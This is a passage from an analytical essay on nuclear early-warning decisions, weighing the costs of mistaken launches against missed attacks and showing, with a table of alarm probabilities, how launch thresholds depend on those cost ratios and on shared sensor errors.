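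Another objection is that killing people by mistake is worse than failing to prevent an enemy from killing them. Many moral traditions make some such distinction. The rule can account for it by increasing F. If deaths from a mistaken launch count ten times as much, F rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the threshold for launching rises from 99% to 99.9%. The threshold for starting engines hardly changes, because a false start normally kills no one.

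The objection is stronger for launches against real attacks. Retaliating also kills people, many of whom had no part in the attack, and may save few lives at home. Someone who counts those deaths fully might conclude that launching makes things worse. M is then zero or negative, and no level of certainty would justify launching. Supporters of deterrence would reply that the threat to retaliate prevents attacks. But that is a reason to be able to retaliate, which a country with survivable submarines can do after the warheads have landed.

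A very large harm can also outweigh everything else in the calculation, even when it is very unlikely. If a missed attack might permanently destroy a country, one could give it so much weight that an alarm with a one-in-a-billion chance of being real would require action. Following this reasoning would mean putting the bombers back on permanent airborne alert.

In the decision to launch, both F and M are vast because a mistaken launch could also destroy a country. Multiplying both by a million doesn't change the threshold. The problem is more serious for precautions, where F looks tiny and M enormous. The remedy is to count all the harm a precaution can do, including provocation, accidents and crews who stop taking alarms seriously. Analysts should also be wary of letting tiny probabilities settle a choice. Nobody can tell an uncaught share of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 30,000, so a decision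 that depends on the difference has no sound basis.

The hardest objection to answer is that the people who set the costs do not bear all of them. A mistaken launch would kill people in the target country first, and fallout could kill others in countries that took no part. None of these people has a say in the threshold. A government that counts only its own citizens will still fear retaliation, but it will set F, the cost of a false alarm, too low.

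Governments may even see some advantage in the risk of accident. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating nuclear launch could make a threat more credible, because leaders would have less control over whether they carry it out. They tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, and found some evidence for it, which they call somewhat inconsistent. Although the study is about automated launch, which goes far beyond automated warning, it shows why a government might accept a risk of accident that its neighbours would reject.

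Blum and Paté-Cornell's model can't account for people who weigh the costs differently, since it assumes that the analyst shares the preferences of a single decision-maker. They admit that their example breaks this assumption, because the US Army and Navy had separate chiefs in 1941. A partial solution is to repeat the calculation with several sets of costs, including one that gives foreign deaths the same weight as deaths at home. For the decision to launch, this raises the cost of a false alarm (F) much more than the cost of a missed attack (M), so launching should require more certainty that an attack is real. But the extra calculations only inform the people who choose the threshold, and don't give anyone else a say in the choice.

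### How much depends on the costs

People will not agree on F and M, so it helps to rearrange the action rule. Launching makes sense only if failing to launch in a real attack would be more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as launching by mistake. The table gives this ratio for each kind of alarm, using the probabilities from the earlier worked example, where the better detector has one-tenth as many false alarms.

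| Evidence of attack | Chance that it is real | Launch only if M is more than |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, calm year, present system | 1 in 2,700 | 2,700 times F |
| One alarm, calm year, better detector | 1 in 270 | 270 times F |
| One alarm, crisis month, present system | 4% | 22 times F |
| One alarm, crisis month, better detector | 31% | 2.2 times F |
| Both sensors, crisis month, present system, a tenth of errors shared | 30% | 2.4 times F |
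| Both sensors, crisis month, better detector, a tenth of errors shared | 81% | 0.24 times F |
| Both sensors, crisis month, present system, errors independent | 98% | 0.02 times F |

Anyone who thinks a mistaken launch is at least as bad as failing to launch during a real attack should refuse to launch on one sensor's warning in all four cases. They don't need to know exactly how much worse one error is than the other, and a tenfold improvement in the detector doesn't change the conclusion. In a calm year, even someone who thinks failing to launch is 100 times worse should refuse.

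With two sensors, the answer depends much more on the costs and on whether the sensors share errors. For the present system in a crisis, if the sensors share a tenth of their errors, the required ratio rises from 0.02 to 2.4, a factor of about 100. A leader who would launch on two independent reports might therefore be badly wrong to launch on two reports that passed through the same model.

The case for starting bomber engines is fairly robust as long as the rival is unlikely to notice or react. With the present system in a calm year, it holds if losing the bombers would be more than 2,700 times as bad as starting the engines on a false alarm. The invented ratio of 10,000 exceeds that threshold by some margin, but even a small chance of provoking a war can eliminate that margin.

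Some choices between warning systems don't depend on the error costs. If one system leads to fewer uncaught false alarms a year and also misses fewer attacks, it is better at every cost ratio, provided the rival's behaviour stays the same. If two systems miss attacks equally often, H cancels out and only the number of uncaught false alarms matters. The costs determine the choice when a system reduces one error but increases the other, and a developer can cause this simply by moving the threshold.
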